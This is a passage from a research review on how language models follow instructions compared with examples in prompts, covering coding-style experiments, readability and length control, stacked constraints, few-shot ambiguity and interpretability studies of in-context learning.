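summed over all the removals. It is close to 0 when the sets are alike and cannot exceed 250. Wang, Chen and colleagues call it robustness, but "persistence" avoids confusion with code that copes with bad input. They also calculated concentration, which is high when a few words carry most of the difference at each step. It uses the entropy H(s) of the weights of the 15 most informative words. Entropy reaches its maximum, log₂ 15 or about 3.91, when all 15 matter equally, and concentration is the sum of log₂ 15 − H(s) over the first half of the removals.

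| Sets compared | Persistence | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, two runs with the original prompt | 1.0 | 7.4 |
| Claude, original prompt and minimal-output prompt | 106.3 | 55.1 |
| Claude with the minimal-output prompt, and o3 | 174.3 | 81.8 |

The instruction reduced printing. The classifier separated Claude's old and new programs with 100% accuracy, mainly by checking whether `print` appeared more than seven times. But the two sets were still easy to distinguish without that word, so the instruction had changed much more than how often Claude used one command. Temperature had a far weaker effect. When it varied between 0.3 and 1, the classifier's accuracy on Claude's programs stayed below 65%.

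Some of these other changes may be less surprising than they seem from the number, because deleting a `print` statement also deletes the words of its message and the variables it displays, and the word counts can include both. The team also had a counting method that skips printing and logging. Repeating this comparison with that method would show how much of the difference is in the rest of the program.

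Claude printed less after the instruction, but its new programs were still further from o3's (174.3) than from its own old ones (106.3). `print` no longer played a major part in the difference from o3. We can't tell from these two figures whether the instruction narrowed the gap, because that depends on how far Claude's original programs were from o3's on the same measure.

### Reading level and length in prose

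In prose, the closest equivalents are requests for a reading level or a length. Both are numbers, which makes a miss easy to measure. *Classroom AI* (2026) gives the formula for the Flesch-Kincaid grade, an estimate of the US school grade at which a reader can understand a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores 9.9. Splitting every sentence in half would lower the score to 6.0, even with the same words. A model can therefore reach the target grade without explaining anything more simply.

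Models often miss the requested reading level. In *RephQA* (2025), four models had to answer public health questions at grades 6, 9, 12 and 15. Their answers got harder as the requested grade rose, but did not reliably match it. At grade 6, most of the models either wrote text that was too difficult or left out qualifiers when they simplified. In health advice, a missing "usually" or "unless you are pregnant" can matter more than a difference of two grades.

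*A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) reviews several studies that show the same pattern and concludes that a single attempt does not reliably control a numerical property of a text. Its proposed system checks the text against a combined readability target and separately checks that the meaning is preserved, so the model cannot reach the target by removing content.

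Models follow length requests better when the requested text is short. In *LIFEBench* (2025), most of the 26 widely used models tested followed requests for short texts reasonably well but did much worse beyond a certain length. Models built to read long inputs did no better, while reasoning models did best. The tested models are now more than a year old, so the length at which they failed is weak evidence about current models.

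Shortening an answer can also lower its quality. *Say Less, Mean Better* describes MinimalLM, a system that combines an instruction with control over when the model stops. Its answers scored 8.04 out of 10 for quality, compared with 8.42 for those of the unmodified models. The original answers scored 6.46 when cut off at the same length. Most of that larger drop came from stopping in the wrong place, which an instruction alone does not prevent.

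### Checkable and vague instructions

A request such as "Make this maintainable" gives neither the model nor the user a way to check whether the job is done. *SWE-NFI* (2026), a benchmark for agents that improve existing code, replaces such goals with 92 rules that a program can check. The rules cover documentation, error handling, library use, coding style and patterns of logic. One concerns mutable default arguments in Python, which can make separate calls to a function share the same list. *Do They Do as They Are Told* (2026) similarly turns the instructions in agent context files into scripts that return a pass or a fail.

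Models don't always follow a rule, even when it is checkable. Kadam reports that on CIFE, a set of 1,000 coding tasks with explicit constraints, models met the strict standard in only 39% to 66% of cases. On SWE-NFI, at most 70% of valid outputs made the improvement and kept the program working. With a checkable rule, though, someone can find the failures and send them back.

Kadam tested this by returning the analysers' warnings to the model for correction. The corrected code had 61% to 64% fewer maintainability problems per 1,000 lines than a single plain attempt, whereas the general request had added some. Compared with the best of four plain attempts, however, the corrected code was not consistently less complex, and the model judge rated it lower for all four models. Checkable instructions suit a developer who cares about the thing being checked, such as a naming rule or a ban on unused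 variables, but they are a poor substitute for judging whether the code is easy to understand.

### Prohibitions

Prohibitions fail more often when the model was already likely to produce the forbidden thing. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes tests like asking for the capital of France while banning the word "Paris". The model used the banned word in 5% of cases where the word's probability without the ban was below 0.2, and in 44% of cases where it was at least 0.8. Mentioning a word in order to ban it can make the word more likely, but this was not the usual cause of failure.

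These figures probably exaggerate the problem for coding style. Banning the word "Paris" conflicts with the task because it is the answer to the question, while most programs run equally well without docstrings or progress messages. A word ban also fails if the model uses the word even once, whereas a developer may be satisfied with 5 print statements instead of 22.

Two of the strongest effects on code came from largely negative instructions. Bohr's prompt discouraged docstrings, and the model wrote far fewer of them. The minimal-output prompt described what Claude should avoid, and Claude printed far less. In both cases the model had a strong habit of doing what the prompt discouraged.

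A positive instruction can work too, as when Zhu and colleagues asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible. None of these studies worded the same preference both positively and negatively, so they don't show that positive wording is generally better. A fair test would compare "do not write docstrings" with something like "start each function body with its first working line". If the output must never contain something the model produces by default, it is safer to search the output for it afterwards.

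### One instruction or many

Models follow a smaller share of their instructions as the number of instructions grows. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, gave open models 538 questions, each with two to ten instructions. A short program could check every instruction, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. Llama-3.3-70B followed 88% of its instructions when it had two and 66% when it had ten. Mixtral-8x7B's share fell from 56% to 39%.

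The decline is worse for a user who needs every instruction followed. If failures were independent, Llama would follow both instructions in about 77% of answers when given two, and all ten in fewer than 2% when given ten.

Elder and colleagues excluded direct contradictions, but they attribute part of the decline to "soft conflicts", pairs of instructions that are difficult but not impossible to satisfy together, such as writing at least 300 words without repeating any. To measure these conflicts, they gave the model each pair separately and counted the responses that broke at least one of the two instructions. They then scored each prompt by adding up the counts for all its pairs and dividing by its number of instructions. The average score rose from 0.24 with two instructions to 2.03 with ten.

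That rise is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because each instruction belongs to one pair in a prompt with two instructions and to nine pairs in a prompt with ten. Dividing each score by that number of pairs gives 0.24 and 0.23, so the average pair was no harder in the longer prompts. The count also includes failures that involve no conflict. A model that misses each instruction 12% of the time will miss at least one of two in about 23% of responses, even if the two instructions never interfere with each other.

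Conflicts between pairs therefore cannot explain much of the decline. Elder and colleagues mention two other causes that fit the figures better. Three instructions can conflict even when no two of them do, as with limits on words, sentences and words per sentence. Models may also follow instructions less reliably when the list is longer. An instruction's position in the list made no consistent difference.

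Repairing the answers helped a little. When Llama rewrote its answers to the ten-instruction prompts five times and a model judge picked the best version, the share of instructions followed rose from 66% to 70%. It reached 75% when the actual checking programs replaced the judge.

Style requests for code can add up in the same way. Kadam's review describes RACE, a benchmark that measures whether code is both correct and meets stated requirements. Almost all models scored close to zero when given five requirements at once.

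Extra instructions can also make the model worse at the task. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, started with problems that a model had already solved. From each correct answer they derived five constraints that the answer already met, one each for length, keywords, style, method and structure. They then added these constraints to the problem and ran the model again. The model's SustainScore is the percentage of problems it still solved, so 100 would mean that the constraints did no harm.

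On code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 92.6 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 50.8, and 7 of the 21 models scored below 60. GPT-4.1-mini had done well on a standard test of instruction following, at 90.9%, so that ability did not protect it. Qi and colleagues also added one constraint at a time, with these average scores for the smaller models:

| Task | Length | Keywords | Style | Method | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
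| Code | 73.9 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 86.9 | 87.4 |
| Mathematics | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.6 | 90.4 | 90.3 |

Requirements about length and particular words damaged code the most, even though both are easy to check and enforce.

The constraints cause only part of the loss, because rewording a problem that a model has solved once is sometimes enough to make it fail. When Qi and colleagues rewrote the mathematics problems to be as long as the constrained versions, without adding any requirements, six models scored between 92.6 and 97.9. With the constraints, they scored between 86.5 and 91.3. The code tests had no such control, so the constraints probably lower code scores by somewhat less than the results suggest. Telling the models to prioritize a correct solution over the constraints did not eliminate the loss.

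A further test on mathematics required between 1 and 16 keywords in the answer. Models met the keyword requirements more than 94% of the time on average but solved only 84% of the problems. Most of the drop in accuracy came with the first five keywords, and checking only whether the answers followed the instructions would not have revealed it.

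## What do examples convey that words do not, and what do they leave out?

A written rule covers only what its author thought to mention, while a sample also shows habits that its author never noticed or could not describe. But a few samples always fit more than one rule. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) uses puzzles built on this ambiguity. If every input of two tokens becomes an output of four, the rule could be to add two tokens or to double the number. An example with three input tokens shows which rule applies, because adding two gives five and doubling gives six.

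### How many rules fit two functions?

Suppose a developer puts these two functions, which resemble Bohr's samples, in a prompt and states no rule:

```python
def load_orders(path):
    return pd.read_csv(path)

def sales_by_region(df):
    return df.groupby("region")["amount"].sum()
```

Each visible feature fits at least two rules.

| Feature of the samples | One rule that fits | Another rule that fits |
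|---|---|---|
| Lower-case names with underscores | Always name things this way | Follow the usual conventions of the language |
| Calls to pandas | Use pandas for tables | Use a library wherever one does the job |
| A single `return` statement | Keep every function to one statement | Keep simple functions short |
| No docstrings or comments | Never write them | Leave them out when the name is enough |
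| No input checks | Never check input | Check input elsewhere in the program |
| No `import` line | Leave out imports | Put imports at the top of the file |

Six choices between two rules give 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and all of them fit both samples. They would lead to quite different code for a 20-line function that merges two files that may be missing a column. The last row shows that copying every omission would be wrong, because the code would crash without the import. Some omissions reflect a preference, while others happen only because the developer didn't paste all of the code.

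### Why absences are harder to infer

A feature that is present can rule out a possibility. Both samples use pandas, so a developer who refuses to use it would not have written either. The missing docstrings rule out much less. Suppose Ann never writes docstrings, while Ben writes them when they seem useful, which is 10% of the time for one-line functions. Ben would leave two such functions undocumented with probability 0.9², or 81%, so the samples favour Ann's rule over Ben's by only 1 / 0.81, about 1.2 to 1. If the samples were long functions that Ben would document 90% of the time, the same omissions would favour Ann's rule by 1 / 0.1², or 100 to 1.

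Language models may not weigh evidence this way, but the calculation fits Bohr's finding that terse samples did not change the docstring rate. To show a model what to leave out, a developer should therefore choose samples where most programmers would have included it.

Models also do poorly when their only task is to find what is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. Answers were graded by F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the missing lines and lists few wrong ones. On code changes from GitHub, no model scored above 40 out of 100. When lines were inserted instead, the three models tested scored at least 86. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the inserted lines came from Harry Potter and were easy to spot in code. But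 putting a placeholder at each gap also raised scores by 35.7% on average, which suggests that models find missing text more easily when something visible marks the gap.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in models that check medical notes against a transcript of the consultation. They measured how reliably each of eight checkers scored a flawed note below its correct version, where 0.5 is chance. The checkers reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. Having the model list the transcript's facts and then look for each one in the note helped, but the more sensitive of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

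Both studies test whether a model can detect an omission, and a model might imitate an omission that it could not report. Still, they suggest that words have an advantage, because an instruction can name what is missing. Bohr's instruction mentioned docstrings, so the model could respond to that mention in the prompt.

### Which rule does a model choose?

When the examples fit more than one rule, the model's existing biases tend to determine which rule it follows. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave two versions of GPT-3 sixteen labelled texts that fitted two rules equally well. In one test, all the texts labelled 1 were positive film reviews and all those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews, so the label could stand for either the opinion or the subject. The researchers then tested the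 models on texts for which the two rules gave different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews.

Both versions generally relied on the opinion rather than on features such as subject, length or final punctuation. On tasks with pairs of sentences, the version without instruction tuning tended to rely on superficial cues such as shared words, while the instruction-tuned version relied on meaning.

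These models are old and the task was classification, so the preferences may not carry over to current models writing code. But the models passed over length and punctuation, among other features, and a model with similar preferences could treat a sample mainly as information about the subject and pick up little of its style.

### Imitating a particular writer

Samples should be most useful for personal style, since few people could describe their own writing well enough to turn it into instructions. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Catch Me If You Can?* with news articles, Enron emails, Reddit posts and blog posts by 400 ordinary authors. GPT-4.1 summarised each text, and six other models each wrote a new text from the summary, with five random samples of the author's other writing in the prompt. Each model produced more than 40,000 texts this way, and four of them also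 wrote from the summary alone.

The researchers trained two kinds of classifier to judge the results. An attribution model ranked the possible authors, and a text succeeded if the real author was among the top five. A verification model predicted whether the same person had written the new text and the original. The table gives the success rates for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The last column shows how often the attribution model recognised the authors' real texts.

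| Texts | Attribution, no samples | Attribution, five samples | Verification, no samples | Verification, five samples | Attribution, real texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 87.7 | 92.2 | 93.9 | 97.4 | 94.9 |
| Emails | 28.9 | 59.6 | 86.0 | 96.4 | 79.8 |
| Reddit | 19.1 | 35.6 | 53.3 | 65.9 | 89.7 |
| Blogs | 19.6 | 44.3 | 10.4 | 21.3 | 95.5 |

The high scores for news are weak evidence of imitation. Even when Gemini had seen none of a journalist's other work, the attribution model ranked the right journalist in its top five of 50 for 88% of the articles Gemini wrote. Guessing would give 10%. Journalists cover distinct topics, and the summary carries the topic into the new article. The verification scores have a similar problem, because the new text and the original share their content.

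It is fairer to measure how far the samples moved the score from its level without samples towards its level for real texts. On attribution, they closed about 60% of that gap for news and emails, a third for blogs and less than a quarter for Reddit. Wang, Tripto and colleagues conclude that informal writing was harder to imitate, but the samples helped with all four kinds of text.

The samples made a larger difference to GPTZero, a program that tries to detect AI writing. It classed 54% of Gemini's emails as human when the prompt had samples and 2% when it had none. For GPT-4o, the figures were 17% and 0.1%. The researchers suspect that GPTZero is tuned to text from GPT models, so the gap between the two models may reflect that tuning.

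The experiment compared a prompt containing samples of the author's writing with a plain prompt containing no information about the author's style. No prompt described that style in words, so the experiment cannot show that samples work better than a description. The prompt with samples also included an instruction to replicate the author's tone, word choice and sentence structure, which the plain prompt lacked. Some of the gain may come from that instruction, although the model could hardly have followed it without the samples.

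### Copying the wrong thing

Samples can also contain patterns that nobody intended. For example, a prompt might list 8 − 7, 1 + 1 and 192 − 189 with their answers, followed by 68 − 60 without one. The first three answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, so a model that continues the sequence will write 4 instead of the correct answer, 8.

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 3, a family of open models, using base-model snapshots released from many points in training. In some tests the answers in the prompt's examples formed a sequence, and in others they were all the same. The version with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) strongly tended to continue the pattern. When it had to count letters after examples that shared one answer, its accuracy stayed near zero throughout pre-training.

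The 32-billion-parameter version did the actual task more often, but it could abruptly lose this ability. On the arithmetic test, it scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary tests were stable throughout pre-training, so they would not have revealed the problem. The drop occurred even though the arithmetic prompts contained 32 examples.

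The researchers designed these prompts to elicit mistakes, and post-training may reduce those mistakes. But ordinary style samples also contain accidental patterns. For example, both functions in the worked case take one argument and deal with sales. Before using a set of samples, it is worth checking whether they share any features that the output should not have.

Wen and colleagues also saw the opposite failure, in which models don't follow the pattern in their examples. When the researchers reversed the labels on film reviews, so that praise counted as negative, the smaller models tended to keep using the normal labels even with 24 or more examples, while the larger ones often picked up the reversed rule. The smaller models were also worse at ignoring accidental patterns.

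#### When content leaks from the samples

A model can copy the content of an example along with its form. In *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, Sadani and Kumar (2026) prompted a small model to replace personal details in documents with realistic fake ones. Their prompt had three fixed examples, each with a real value and its replacement. The model often returned one of those replacements regardless of the input. For example, it changed a Chinese, a Japanese and a German name to "Alice Johnson", the name in the first example.

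The model had only 1.7 billion parameters, each compressed to about one bit. Sadani and Kumar attribute the copying to the prompt because a 1.58-bit version gave identical outputs on five problem cases. But that version is almost as heavily compressed, so a comparison with the uncompressed model would be more convincing.

To remedy this, they built a pool of four to eight examples for each language or date format and drew three from the matching pool for each input. The German name then became "Anna Becker", and a date written as 11-Jul-1998 kept its format. They report that all 482 calls to the model succeeded, but they counted a call as a success if the output was not empty and did not repeat the input. None of the 509 calls in the failed first attempt had repeated the input either. The individual outputs, which now suited the language, are better evidence that the change worked.

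The model still copied from the small pools, which reduced variety. The researchers used the altered documents to train a program that finds personal details, then tested it on unaltered ones. The program's F1 score was 0.346 when the language model supplied the replacement names, addresses and dates, and 0.506 when a conventional generator chose them at random, even though the model's replacements made the text read more naturally by an automatic measure. Varied, well-matched examples can therefore make each output look right while the outputs as a group remain too similar. That similarity matters little when the output is a single function, but it is a serious problem for test data or a hundred product descriptions.

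### When showing works better than telling

An instruction can limit the length of an answer without showing what a good short answer contains. *Chain of Draft* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, usually in full sentences. Its prompt asks for steps of at most five words and includes examples written by the researchers. In one, about a boy who has 20 lollipops, gives some away and keeps 12, the reasoning is little more than "20 - x = 12".

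They tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the average number of output tokens in brackets.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning, with examples | 95.4 (205) | 95.8 (190) |
| Full reasoning, no examples | 94.8 (278) | 90.4 (249) |
| Terse reasoning, with examples | 91.1 (44) | 91.4 (40) |
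| Terse reasoning, no examples | 84.4 (76) | 65.5 (74) |

The instruction alone cut the output by about 70% for both models, compared with 79% when examples were included. The examples mattered more for accuracy, especially with Claude. Without them, Claude's accuracy with terse reasoning fell 26 points to 65.5%, barely above the 61.9% it got with no reasoning. Full reasoning also lost 5 points without examples, so some of the 26-point loss comes from having no examples of any kind.

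Claude wrote briefly when asked, but what it wrote did little to help solve the problem. The handwritten examples showed which parts of the reasoning to keep. Xu and colleagues suggest that models need such help because this brief style is rare in their training data. If so, examples should be most valuable for styles that a model has seldom seen. The experiment did not test the examples without the five-word rule, so it does not measure their effect alone.

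The benefit may also depend on the model and the task. Four models with fewer than 4 billion parameters scored 8 to 27 points lower with terse reasoning than with full reasoning. *Chain of Draft for Software Engineering* (2025) points out that software tasks depend more on context and precision than mathematical problems do, so the savings may not carry over to code.

#### Exact formats and edge cases

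For code, an example can also state in words what a function should return. Two terse sample functions would not show what `average_price` should do with an empty list, but the sentence "If the input is an empty list, the output is `None`" specifies it.

*The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, by Khojah and colleagues, tested examples of this kind on 221 Python tasks. Each task came with two examples, usually one typical case and one edge case. The team combined them with four other techniques, including a role for the model and the first line of the function, to make 32 versions of every prompt.

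The examples raised pass rates for GPT-4o and Llama 3 but had no significant effect for Mistral. To find out why prompts failed, the researchers looked at 40 failed functions that had passed under at least one other prompt. Examples had helped mainly where the task description was unclear about edge cases or input and output formats. A more precise description might have helped as much, but a prompt writer can add a useful example without noticing what the description lacks.

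The code that passed its tests was not better in other respects. Prompts with examples or the function's first line led to more warnings from Pylint, a Python code checker. In GPT-4o's code, 71% of the functions written from examples lacked a descriptive docstring. The figure was 22% when the prompt listed the available packages, asked for step-by-step thinking and gave the model the role of a developer who follows best practice. That role is itself an instruction about quality, so the examples do not account for the whole difference. But code problems rose by more than a third when the researchers added examples to a prompt with the role and step-by-step thinking.

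Khojah and colleagues examined quality only in functions that passed. Examples may have helped functions for some harder tasks pass, and harder tasks tend to need messier code. The researchers accept that this explains some of the differences in quality, but consider them too large for it to be the only cause. The examples also made the functions more complex, perhaps because an edge case usually needs its own branch, but none of the 32 prompts produced code more complex than the human versions.

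Whether a missing docstring is a fault depends on the user. Pylint reports it as one, but the developer in Bohr's experiment would have been pleased to see no docstring. These examples contained no code to imitate, so they could not show whether the user wanted docstrings, and anyone who cares about docstrings would have to mention them.

### Choosing the samples

Adding more samples of the same kind does little to improve imitation. When Wang, Tripto and colleagues varied the number of samples from two to ten, their measures hardly changed. They also tested more carefully chosen samples on three of the models, with a smaller set of texts.

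Matching the length of the samples to the text the model had to write did not reliably improve its imitation of a writer. Attribution changed by −0.9 to +2.1 percentage points. A measure of how closely word use and sentence patterns matched each author's usual profile fell by 2 to 15 points across all four kinds of text. GPTZero classed far more Reddit posts as human, 51.5% against 10.9%, but fewer emails and news articles.

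Another reason to match length in code is that a function shows whether the developer wants comments or checks only if it is long enough to need them. This follows from the calculation about Ann and Ben, but none of these experiments tests it.

Samples on the same topic as the new text lowered attribution scores by 9 points for news and 33 for emails. The researchers think that a narrow set of samples shows too little of an author's range. But the profile measure changed by less than 3 points, so the drop may partly reflect subject matter, which the attribution model also uses. Samples on different topics seem safer, and they also make the language model less likely to mistake the topic for part of the style.

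#### Samples that separate the rules

The most direct way to resolve ambiguity is to give a sample that fits only the intended rule. Si and colleagues tested this against several alternatives. They tried to steer models towards the rule the models generally favoured less, and the table shows how often the models followed it. A rate of 50% means the model has no preference.

| Added to the ambiguous prompt | GPT-3, no instruction tuning | GPT-3, instruction-tuned |
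|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| An instruction naming the rule | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Some samples that fit only that rule | 65.5% | 51.6% |
| Labels with a meaning, such as "short" and "long" | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| A reason after each sample | 61.2% | 64.3% |

Clearer examples worked better than the instruction for the model without instruction tuning, where the instruction had no effect. For the tuned model, both worked about equally well, and adding a written reason after each example worked best. No method came close to 100%, and some habits hardly changed. For example, the tuned model kept sorting reviews by opinion even when an instruction and clearer examples indicated that it should sort them by punctuation.

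A style prompt could explain a code example with a sentence such as "This has no docstring because the name explains it". The sentence should go outside the code, or the model may treat it as an example of how to write comments.

A pair of good and bad samples applies the same idea. Showing the long `average_price` as the version to avoid and the short one as the version to prefer would rule out everything they share, such as the naming, as the reason for the preference. That would leave the docstring, the checks and the extra variables. The pair also makes the absence of a docstring visible, since only the long version has one.

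Direct tests of such pairs for coding style seem to be lacking. The pairs are also risky because the bad version puts unwanted code into the prompt, and models sometimes copy code from the prompt. Giving each version a short label and stating the difference in a sentence should reduce that risk, but the prompt then relies on an instruction as well as examples.

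## How does a model process an instruction and an example?

Comparing outputs shows what a prompt changed, but not how. To find out how, researchers alter the examples in a prompt one feature at a time, or record and change a model's internal activity as it reads. Most of this work uses short tasks with one right answer, such as labelling a review or naming a capital city, so it does not test whether the results apply to coding style.

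### The experiment with random labels

The best-known result, now mainly of historical interest, comes from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu et al., 2022), which tested six models, the largest of which was GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Each prompt contained 16 examples, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new case to label. In one version the examples had correct labels, and in another the labels were drawn at random from the same set.

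Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and models usually still scored higher with randomly labeled examples than with none. But with two possible labels, about half of the random ones are correct by chance. When every label was wrong, the model GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification, though it still did better than without examples.

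Min and colleagues then kept the labels uninformative and changed the other features of the examples.

| What they changed | Replacement | Further effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Input text | Random sentences from an unrelated source | 3 to 16 points lower in three of four set-ups |
| Set of labels | Random English words | 5 to 16 points lower when the model had to produce the label |
| Pairing of text and label | Texts alone, or labels alone | About as bad as no examples, or worse |

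Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show a model what kind of text to expect, which answers are possible, and how to lay them out. The model can already tell a good review from a bad one. If the same holds for style, a sample function would mostly convey layout and the range of acceptable outputs. They suspected that instructions also work by activating existing abilities, but left that for others to test.

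### What later work corrected

The claim that correct labels hardly matter was too broad. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) measured the effect on 17 datasets by fitting a straight line:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of correct labels)

The slope β₁ averaged 0.309, so going from all correct to all wrong labels would lower accuracy by about 31 points. It ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, the value for a set of hate-speech posts. The slope was lowest on tasks the models could barely do even with correct labels, so an average that includes them understates how much labels matter on other tasks. Accuracy can also understate the effect of wrong labels. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that random labels reduced the probability models assigned to the right answer more clearly than they reduced accuracy.

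Larger models can even follow examples that contradict the usual meaning of the labels. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped every label in the examples, as Wen and colleagues did with film reviews. Measured against the normal labels, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the swapped labels. Small models again largely kept to the normal meaning. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) redirected the answers of post-trained models by relabelling the examples.

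The other part of the 2022 result, that examples convey format and the range of answers, has held up better. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, tested it on four instruction-tuned models, including ChatGPT. They separated three ways in which examples can raise a score. The model may stop giving answers outside the permitted set, such as "neutral" when only "positive" and "negative" are allowed. It may stop phrasing a permitted answer in a form that the scoring program does not recognise. Or it may judge the case better, which they measured as

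(wrong answers that became right − right answers that became wrong) / all answers

counting only answers that were usable both with and without examples. Suppose that examples turn 12 unusable answers out of 100 into correct ones, correct 8 wrong answers and spoil 7 right ones. Accuracy rises by 13 points, but better judgement accounts for only one of them.

Five randomly chosen examples improved results for every model and task, both by making more answers permitted ones and by making their phrasing recognisable. The examples' effect on judgement was unstable and, on every dataset, negative for at least one model. Wrong labels damaged judgement but hardly changed how often the answers were usable. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) reports a similar result for models that take audio input, where shuffling the labels did not change compliance with the format.

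Long and colleagues also replaced the examples with an instruction that listed the permitted labels. The instruction worked about as well as the examples for every model except Llama 2, and adding examples to it brought little further benefit. So examples may add little when one sentence can fully describe a format, but most coding styles are harder to describe in full than a list of two labels.

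In a test closer to style, the same researchers rewrote example summaries and short stories in more formal language, in the active voice or in the passive voice, without telling the model to adopt that style. They scored the model's texts by how many words and phrases those texts shared with human versions. On summaries of chat messages, ChatGPT scored 25.5 without examples, 28.8 with the original examples and 26.7 with the formal ones. The human summaries were informal, so the drop from 28.8 to 26.7 suggests that the model copied the formal wording, although the score does not measure formality. ChatGPT still scored higher with formal examples than with none, perhaps because they showed how long and detailed a summary should be.

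### How a model reads an example

A language model processes its prompt in a series of layers. For each token, it keeps an internal state, a long list of numbers that every layer adds to. Components called attention heads carry information from the states of earlier tokens to those of later ones.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters use labelled examples. Their prompts paired sentences with arbitrary labels, so that pleasant sentences might end in "foo" and unpleasant ones in "bar". The process has three main steps:

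1. In the middle layers, about twenty heads copy the type of each sentence, such as pleasant, into the state of the label that follows it.
2. When the model reaches the new sentence, heads in the upper layers compare its type with the stored types and copy the labels that match.
3. Other heads push against the most recent label, which the model would otherwise favour.

Gao and Gao measured these steps rather than just inferring them from which heads were active. They built pairs of prompts that differed in one sentence or label, then moved activity from one prompt into the other to see whether the answer changed. In Qwen3-4B, moving the output of only twenty upper-layer heads carried over about 60% of the difference between two such prompts.

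They also used meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", and measured how strongly the model preferred the correct label. This preference, measured in nats, is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the correct label is than the other. By comparing normal labels with swapped ones, they split the preference into a part that followed the examples and a part that followed the meaning of the words. With normal labels, Qwen3-4B's total preference was 5.4 nats, of which 2.9 came from the examples and about 2.5 from word meaning. With swapped labels, the two parts oppose each other and almost cancel.

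This split may explain much of the result from 2022. If random labels removed the whole contribution of the examples, word meaning alone would still favour the right answer by 2.5 nats, or about 12 to 1. Something similar could happen with style, with a model's habits in place of word meaning. Bohr's model kept writing docstrings after seeing two functions without them, which would fit a habit that outweighed the examples. This is an analogy, since Gao and Gao studied the choice between two labels and did not study instructions or longer outputs.

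### Do instructions and examples produce the same internal signal?

A prompt can ask for a country's capital in words, or it can give examples such as "Japan, Tokyo" and "Chile, Santiago". *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the two kinds of prompt produce the same activity inside the model. The study used function vectors, which are patterns of activations that make a model perform a task when added to its internal state. Earlier researchers had extracted these vectors from examples, and Davidson and colleagues extended the method to instructions.

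They first collected prompts on which the model succeeded at a task, and averaged the output of each attention head at the last token of the prompt. Call this average ā. Next, they wrote prompts of a similar form that did not convey the task. For examples, they shuffled the answers, so that Japan might go with Santiago. For instructions, they substituted random tokens, ordinary text or an instruction for another task. They then set one head's output to ā while the model read the uninformative prompt, and scored the head by how much this helped:

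score = P(correct answer | uninformative prompt, head set to ā) − P(correct answer | uninformative prompt)

Here P is the probability of the first token of the correct answer. Suppose the model gives "Cairo" a probability of 5% after the uninformative prompt and 12% after the change. The head then scores 0.07. The function vector for a task is the sum of the averages ā of the 20 heads that scored highest across tasks:

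v = Σ ā, over the 20 heads

Finally, they added v to the model's state about a third of the way through its layers. The tests covered 50 datasets and several models, mainly versions of Llama with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

Adding a vector derived from instructions raised the best models' accuracy from below 20% to above 50% when the prompt contained only a question, such as "Egypt". Vectors derived from examples were even more effective, but they were tested separately, on prompts containing ten examples with shuffled answers.

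#### Mostly different heads

Instructions and examples shared 7 of their top 20 heads in the 3-billion-parameter models and 4 in the 8-billion-parameter ones, so the two kinds of prompt rely on mostly different parts of the model. But the overlap is much larger than chance would produce. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 heads (28 layers of 24), so two random sets of 20 would share 0.6 heads on average.

The choice of 20 heads is also somewhat arbitrary. The top heads for examples had much higher scores than those for instructions, which suggests that the model processes an instruction using more heads. A list of 20 may therefore leave out many heads that matter almost as much as those on it. But the lists stayed similar when the researchers varied the length of the instructions and the type of uninformative prompt, so noise probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

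Another test chose heads using either instructions or examples, then used their activity recorded with the other. Accuracy fell either way, but usually less when the heads were chosen with instructions and their activity was recorded with examples. The heads that matter for instructions therefore seem to play a minor part in processing examples, while the main heads for examples are less useful for instructions.

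#### Adding both vectors

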